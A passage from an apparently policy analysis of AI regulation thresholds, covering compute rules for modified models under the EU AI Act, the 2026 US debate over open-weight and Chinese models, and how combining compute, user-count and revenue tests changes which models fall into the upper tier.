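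For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 10^25. If the modifying firm neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of the upper-tier threshold (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) instead, so the result can depend on what the firm knows.

| Compute used for the modification | Firm knows the original figure | Firm cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
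| 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider | Provider |

Because the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, a firm that becomes a provider enters that tier too. It must notify the Commission and assess the risks of its version. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. If the original model were below 10^25 FLOP, the firm would have only the ordinary duties, and only for its modification.

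Under the middle row of the table, the original developer has some influence over other firms' duties. If the developer publishes its compute figure, a firm that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays outside the rules for providers. If the developer keeps the figure secret and nobody can estimate it, the same firm enters the upper tier.

The test suits firms that invest heavily in changing a model, but it does not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards. At $2 an hour for an A100 chip, $3,000 buys about 1,500 hours, or at most 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about one six-thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP that would make the person a provider of the modified model. Reaching that threshold on the same chips would cost at least $18 million.

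Several smaller modifications can also add up. If three firms in turn each use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model further, they add 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no single firm exceeds a third of the original figure. The last version could differ greatly from the first without any of the three becoming its provider.

The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so it could still treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it uses little compute. It has described the criterion as a way to keep most fine-tuning free of developers' duties, and the criterion does that. The better remedy for removed safeguards is to test the original model before release on the assumption that somebody will remove them.

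### The American dispute over open weights

In the United States, the dispute in 2026 has mostly been about whether to restrict open-weight models at all. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that this came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. By 28 July the letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 by 3 August.

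The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argue that open weights increase competition, give customers more control and help defenders find weaknesses. Many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral publish models of their own. But the signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

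Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale copying of models' outputs.

The two sides are closer on testing than this suggests, since the letter also supports rigorous evaluation. They differ over what should justify a restriction. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a service that its developer can switch off. But nobody can recall released weights, so restricting them after a demonstrated harm is too late to prevent the next one. A failed test before release would be better evidence to act on.

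The federal government has so far chosen voluntary testing. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on Chinese open-weight models. They had investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use such models, and had received classified briefings. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairs compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

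In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) writes that the report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the chairs would stop organisations from buying the models with federal cybersecurity grants. These rules would bind the organisations that use the models, which the United States can supervise even though it mostly cannot supervise developers in China.

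The proposed bans depend on a model's country of origin, not on its capabilities or reach. They would cover a small Chinese translation model but not an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability as Zhipu's. The chairs argue that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have hidden faults and companies should prepare for them wherever a model comes from. The evidence on cyber capabilities is stronger, but it supports testing every capable open-weight model, including American ones.

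Uren agrees with the chairs that the United States needs competitive open-weight models of its own. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) similarly argues for developing safer ones. Better alternatives could reduce the use of risky models without a ban, although an attacker would still choose whichever model worked best.

The chairs also recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. With a bill of materials, a bank using Composer 2 would know that it also depends on Kimi, and a regulator could count the bank among Kimi's users.

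## Combining several measures into one rule

A regulator can check a model's training compute before release but can count its users only afterwards, and it may never get an exact count for an open-weight model. A law that relies on several measures therefore has to define how they combine. It can place a model in the upper tier for crossing every threshold or for crossing any one of them, add the measures into a score, or use them only to open an inquiry. The same model can be in the upper tier under one of these rules and outside it under another, even if the thresholds are the same.

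### Which measures to combine

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible measures into four groups: traits of the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees; resources used to build the model, such as training compute; traits of the model, such as its score on a hacking test; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. Legislators should choose measures that fit the purpose of the law. They can exempt small companies to protect start-ups, use test results to prevent misuse, or measure impact if they worry about large-scale disruption.

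The California Report cautions against general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were small by some conventional measures in 2025, such as number of employees. A size test can miss such developers and include a large industrial group that is only trying out AI. Measures of impact fit concerns about reach much better, but developers may not have the data needed to calculate them, especially for open models.

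Regulating companies by their spending on AI, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, would answer part of the objection to size tests, because it would exclude large groups that are only trying out AI. A company also changes more slowly than its models, so a regulator could supervise all of its work, including unreleased models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions developer-focused governance as a prospect for the EU, as more efficient training and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) undermine compute thresholds.

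But a spending test misses a developer that builds a capable model cheaply, and officials in Brussels or Washington can hardly audit a private company in Hangzhou. Spending also doesn't indicate a model's reach.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are imprecise but want to repair them. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose several corrections. For example, distillation, in which a model gains ability from another model, may reduce the training compute needed by up to nine-tenths. They propose that regulators adjust for this by multiplying a distilled model's training compute by up to ten, so a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 3 × 10^25 and cross the AI Act's threshold. The regulator would have to know how the developer made the model, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the estimates come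 from experiments designed for other purposes.

Computation at the time of use is harder to correct for. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually make up for about 100 times less training computation by using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer. The developer of an API-only model can limit how much is used per answer, but users of an open-weight model set that amount themselves, so a model below the threshold may perform like one above it on some tasks.

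These weaknesses matter less if compute is only the first filter, which is how the California Report would have legislators use it, if at all. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes compute as the common initial metric for finding models that need closer evaluation, and it advises setting risk thresholds with a margin of safety. A regulator can do the same for reach. If it worries about models with 10 million users and expects counts to be up to 20 percent too low, it can set the threshold at 8 million.

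A measure is also more useful if outsiders can verify it. The California Report warns, based on experience in New York, that a policy may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify the compute and test results that developers declare. User counts need similar checks, but the regulator can get them from hosts as well as developers.

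### Four models under four rules

Four invented models show how much the method of combination matters.

| Model | Training compute | Monthly users in the EU | Business customers in the EU | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in a mass-market chat service | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 80 million | 50,000 | €12 billion |
| Frontier open-weight model from a foreign firm | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 to 15 million (estimate) | None registered | €40 million |
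| Older, weaker model in a messaging app | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 60 million of the app's 200 million | None | €30 billion |
| API-only model | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 million, through customers' apps | 12,000 | €200 million |

The thresholds are 10^25 FLOP of compute, 10 million users, 10,000 business customers and €500 million in revenue. A joint rule covers a model only if it exceeds all three thresholds for compute, users and revenue. An alternative rule covers a model if it exceeds any one of the thresholds for compute, users or business customers. The alternative rule leaves out revenue because otherwise any large company with a small model would qualify.

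For the weighted score, the regulator expresses each measure as a percentage of its threshold, with a maximum of 200:

score = 0.4 × compute + 0.4 × users + 0.2 × business customers

A model enters the tier at 100 points. Under the inquiry rule, the regulator examines any model that crosses one of the alternative rule's thresholds, and the duties start only if the regulator then designates it.

| Model | Joint rule | Alternative rule | Weighted score | Inquiry rule |
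|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | In | In | 200: in | Examined, probably designated |
| Open-weight model | Out, because of revenue | In, because of compute | 92 to 140: uncertain | Examined, probably designated for its capabilities |
| Messaging app | Out, because of compute | In, because of users | 88: out | Examined, probably designated for its reach |
| API-only model | Out | In, because of business customers | 76: out | Examined, outcome depends on the customers |

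The joint rule puts only the chat service in the tier. It misses the open-weight model, which is nearly as advanced, because the firm gives the weights away and earns little. It also misses the messaging app's model, although 60 million people use it. Adding a user count to the American laws' existing conditions would not bring in any popular model that they now miss, because a model would still have to meet the other conditions.

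Joint rules that include a training-cost threshold can also weaken as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered newly trained models only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If computing prices halved, a training run that cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall below the threshold, although the resulting model would be just as capable.

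The alternative rule puts all four models in the tier. This may be unnecessary for the API-only model, since its 12,000 customers could be mostly translators and small shops. The rule would also include advanced models that hardly anyone uses, which is sensible if the concern is dangerous capabilities but pointless if it is political slant.

An alternative rule, which covers a model that meets any one of the thresholds, wrongly includes more harmless models, while a joint rule, which requires a model to meet all of them, misses more dangerous ones. If each of three tests wrongly includes 5 percent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, an alternative rule includes about 14 percent of harmless models. If each test correctly identifies 90 percent of dangerous models, again independently, a joint rule identifies only about 73 percent of them. Both effects would be smaller in practice,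 because the most advanced models are often popular too and the measures therefore overlap. A joint rule is also easier to avoid, because a company only has to stay below whichever threshold is easiest for it. Banks bunch below asset thresholds, which suggests that some AI companies would do the same.

The weighted score depends heavily on the maximum of 200, although it looks more balanced. The maximum limits compute and users to 80 points each, so no model enters the tier on one measure alone. The messaging app's model therefore stays out however many people use it. Without the limit, that model would score 248 and the open-weight model at least 172, so both would enter the tier. But any model with 25 million users would then qualify by users alone, and any model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would qualify by compute alone. The score would work much like an alternative rule with higher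 thresholds, except that moderate results on several measures could also add up to qualify a model.

Missing data cause another problem for a score. Whether a score covers the open-weight model depends on where its true user count falls between 3 million and 15 million. Under the alternative rule, the model's compute is enough to decide whether it is covered. Bank supervisors avoid this problem because every bank reports every indicator. An AI regulator that treated an unknown user count as zero would systematically favour open-weight models, while one that assumed the highest estimate would penalise them for giving their users privacy.

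An inquiry is the best way to assess the API-only model, because the regulator can find out whether the 12,000 customers include hospitals and banks. The regulator can also designate the messaging app's model for its reach and the open-weight model for its capabilities. But inquiries take time. The Commission took about ten months with ChatGPT. If an authority can complete eight inquiries a year and 30 models cross a threshold at once, it will need almost four years to reach the last one. A deadline would help. For example, a model could enter the tier automatically after six months unless the regulator decides otherwise.

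Legislators can reduce the alternative rule's needless burdens by linking each threshold to its own duties. Crossing the compute threshold would require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and crossing the user threshold would require tests for slanted or harmful answers. The messaging company would have to check the answers its model gives 60 million people about an election, but would not have to guard an outdated model against theft. The foreign firm would have to test its open-weight model before uploading it, without anyone having to count its users first. The API-only model's developer might only be asked who its 12,000 customers are. This approach follows the California Report's advice to match the threshold to the purpose, although a company could have several sets of duties at once.

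### One threshold for countries of different sizes

The EU's threshold of 45 million users is a tenth of its population, but 23 of its 27 member states, and most countries in the world, have fewer than 45 million inhabitants. Most countries could therefore never apply the same number to their own users, while a threshold of a tenth of the population would cover very small services in small countries. The populations in the table are approximate.

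| Place | Population | A tenth of the population | 45 million as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 146 million | 3% |
| EU | 450 million | 45 million | 10% |
| Germany | 84 million | 8.4 million | 54% |
| Kenya | 57 million | 5.7 million | 79% |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | 140,000 | More than everyone |
| Malta | 570,000 | 57,000 | More than everyone |

An absolute number of users suits harms to individuals, while a share of the population suits harms to public debate. Suppose one model has 100,000 users in Estonia and another has 100,000 in India. If one user in 10,000 receives dangerous medical advice, each model endangers ten people, and an absolute number treats the models equally. But the Estonian users are about 7 percent of their country's population, enough to affect a close election if the model has a political slant, while the Indian users are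 less than a hundredth of a percent of theirs.

A threshold based only on a percentage of the population could put a Maltese homework app with 60,000 users in the upper tier and leave out a German one with 8 million. The Maltese company might not survive the cost of an annual audit. A minimum number of users would exempt it, but if the minimum were 1 million, Malta could never apply its own threshold, because it has fewer people than that. Small countries could instead impose lighter duties, such as answering the regulator's questions, on services that meet only the percentage threshold.

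The EU's single count has the opposite weakness, because it can hide heavy use in one member state. If 900,000 Estonians used a model trained mainly on Estonian, about two-thirds of the country would depend on it, but the model would have only 2 percent of the users needed to cross the EU threshold. The EU could add a second test, such as whether a model's users in any member state make up at least a third of the population and number at least 300,000. In Estonia, a model would need about 470,000 users to meet this test. In Malta, a third of the population is 190,000, so the 300,000 minimum would apply, which is more than half the population.

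National thresholds, whether set as a number of users or a share of the population, work poorly for a model with moderate use in many countries. A model with 5 million users in each of forty countries has 200 million in total, but a national threshold of 45 million would miss it in every country. A threshold of a tenth of the population would include it only in countries with fewer than 50 million people, so Poland would supervise it but Germany would not. If the forty countries shared their counts and set a common threshold of 100 million, all of them would supervise it.

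Regulators could use the shared count to decide whether the model enters the tier, and local use to decide which authorities act. A country with 2,000 users might only receive the test results, while one with 5 million would also test the model in its own languages. Where two supervisors have similar rules, one could rely on the other's tests for dangerous capabilities, as the EU sometimes relies on foreign regulators' supervision of clearing houses.

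All the countries would have to count users in the same way. If France counted everyone who sent at least one request a month and Kenya only those who sent more than five, the sum would mean little. For open-weight models, the countries would be adding up ranges, so if each of the forty estimated between 1 million and 4 million users, the total could be anywhere from 40 million to 160 million. Random survey errors would partly cancel out across countries, but errors from a shared assumption would not. If every country assumed that 20 percent of downloaders still use a model and the true figure was 10 percent, every estimate of private use would be twice as high as it should be.

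Counting users has a diplomatic advantage over measuring a company's wealth because it ignores where the developer is from, but it does not prevent disputes. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Washington accuses the EU of unfairly targeting American companies, while the Commission says its digital laws apply wherever a company is based. In July 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the same law that now covers ChatGPT. To agree on a shared count, governments would also have to trust each other's figures, which may be the harder part.

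### Raising the compute threshold

Compute thresholds go out of date much faster than a fixed number of users, which stays meaningful as long as the population changes slowly. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at around 20 at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 by April 2025, two of them above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

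To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning first project the total computation for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assign 40 percent of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The database they use includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But some of the models may never come to the EU market, so the AI Office will not necessarily have 165 models to supervise.

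The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, without a new vote on the whole law. It says it might adjust the threshold or add others so that the tier continues to contain the most advanced models. Adding a threshold for users would be awkward, because models above the present threshold are presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the number of people using a model is poor evidence of what it can do.

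Pressure to raise the threshold began before the rules were enforceable. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. Reducing the burden on local companies and improving accuracy are both reasons to change the threshold, but only accuracy helps much in deciding where to set it.

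An internal Commission note from February 2026 made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The amendments that took effect in July did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

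There is no sign that the European Commission had raised the compute threshold by late November 2026. That month, the AI Act's scientific panel discussed its first areas of work, including cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's summary, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention the threshold.

Raising the compute threshold to 10^26, as the JRC study by Erben and colleagues recommends, would put all four invented models below it, so none would remain in the tier under the joint rule. Under the alternative rule, the chat service, the messaging app's model and the API-only model would stay because of their users or customers. The open-weight model would stay only if it had more than 10 million users, which nobody can establish. A higher compute threshold makes a reach test more useful, because a larger number of popular models fall below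 the threshold. It also widens the worst gap, since a capable open-weight model can leave the tier before anyone has tested it.

### Measuring against the largest training run

A law could define the tier relative to the largest training run so far, instead of raising a fixed number every few years. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the tier would include any model trained with at least a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35.

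The number of new models above a relative threshold should stay stable because of how developers are expected to divide their computation. Each tenfold range of model size has received roughly ten times as much total computation as the range below it. Each model in the higher range also needs about ten times as much, so every range contains about the same number of models. Suppose each range gains 15 new models a year. When the largest run reaches 10^26 FLOP, one range lies above a fixed threshold of 10^25, so 15 new models cross it in a year. When the largest run reaches 10^27, two ranges lie above the threshold, so 30 new models cross it. A relative threshold always covers one range, so the number stays at 15.

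That would make an authority's workload much easier to plan. But a relative threshold selects models for how advanced they are, not how dangerous they are. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone attack a hospital's network, it can still do so after another company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. But the new run would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would leave the older model outside the tier and could release the company's competitors from their duties.

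An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have done nearly the reverse. Pistillo and Villalobos note that it extended to models that could reasonably match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That standard stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. If training became three times more efficient each year, a model could meet the standard with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. The tier would not drop a dangerous model merely because a more advanced one existed, but it would grow every year, and developers would have to predict a model's performance before training it.

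A relative threshold also depends on a figure that developers may keep secret, so a company that knows its own compute exactly could still be unable to tell whether it is in the tier. The regulator could solve this by publishing a threshold each January, based on the largest run it knows of, and applying it to every model whose training starts that year.

The rule needs one more safeguard for open-weight models, because they may still be gaining users when the frontier advances. The hypothetical open-weight model could leave the tier just as its number of users grows from 3 million to 15 million. The law could classify a model by the threshold in force when its training started and keep it in the tier for as long as people use it widely. With 15 new models a year, the tier would contain up to 45 after three years, or fewer if some fall out of use. The authority could spend most of its time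 testing new models and rely on hosts to report incidents with the older ones.
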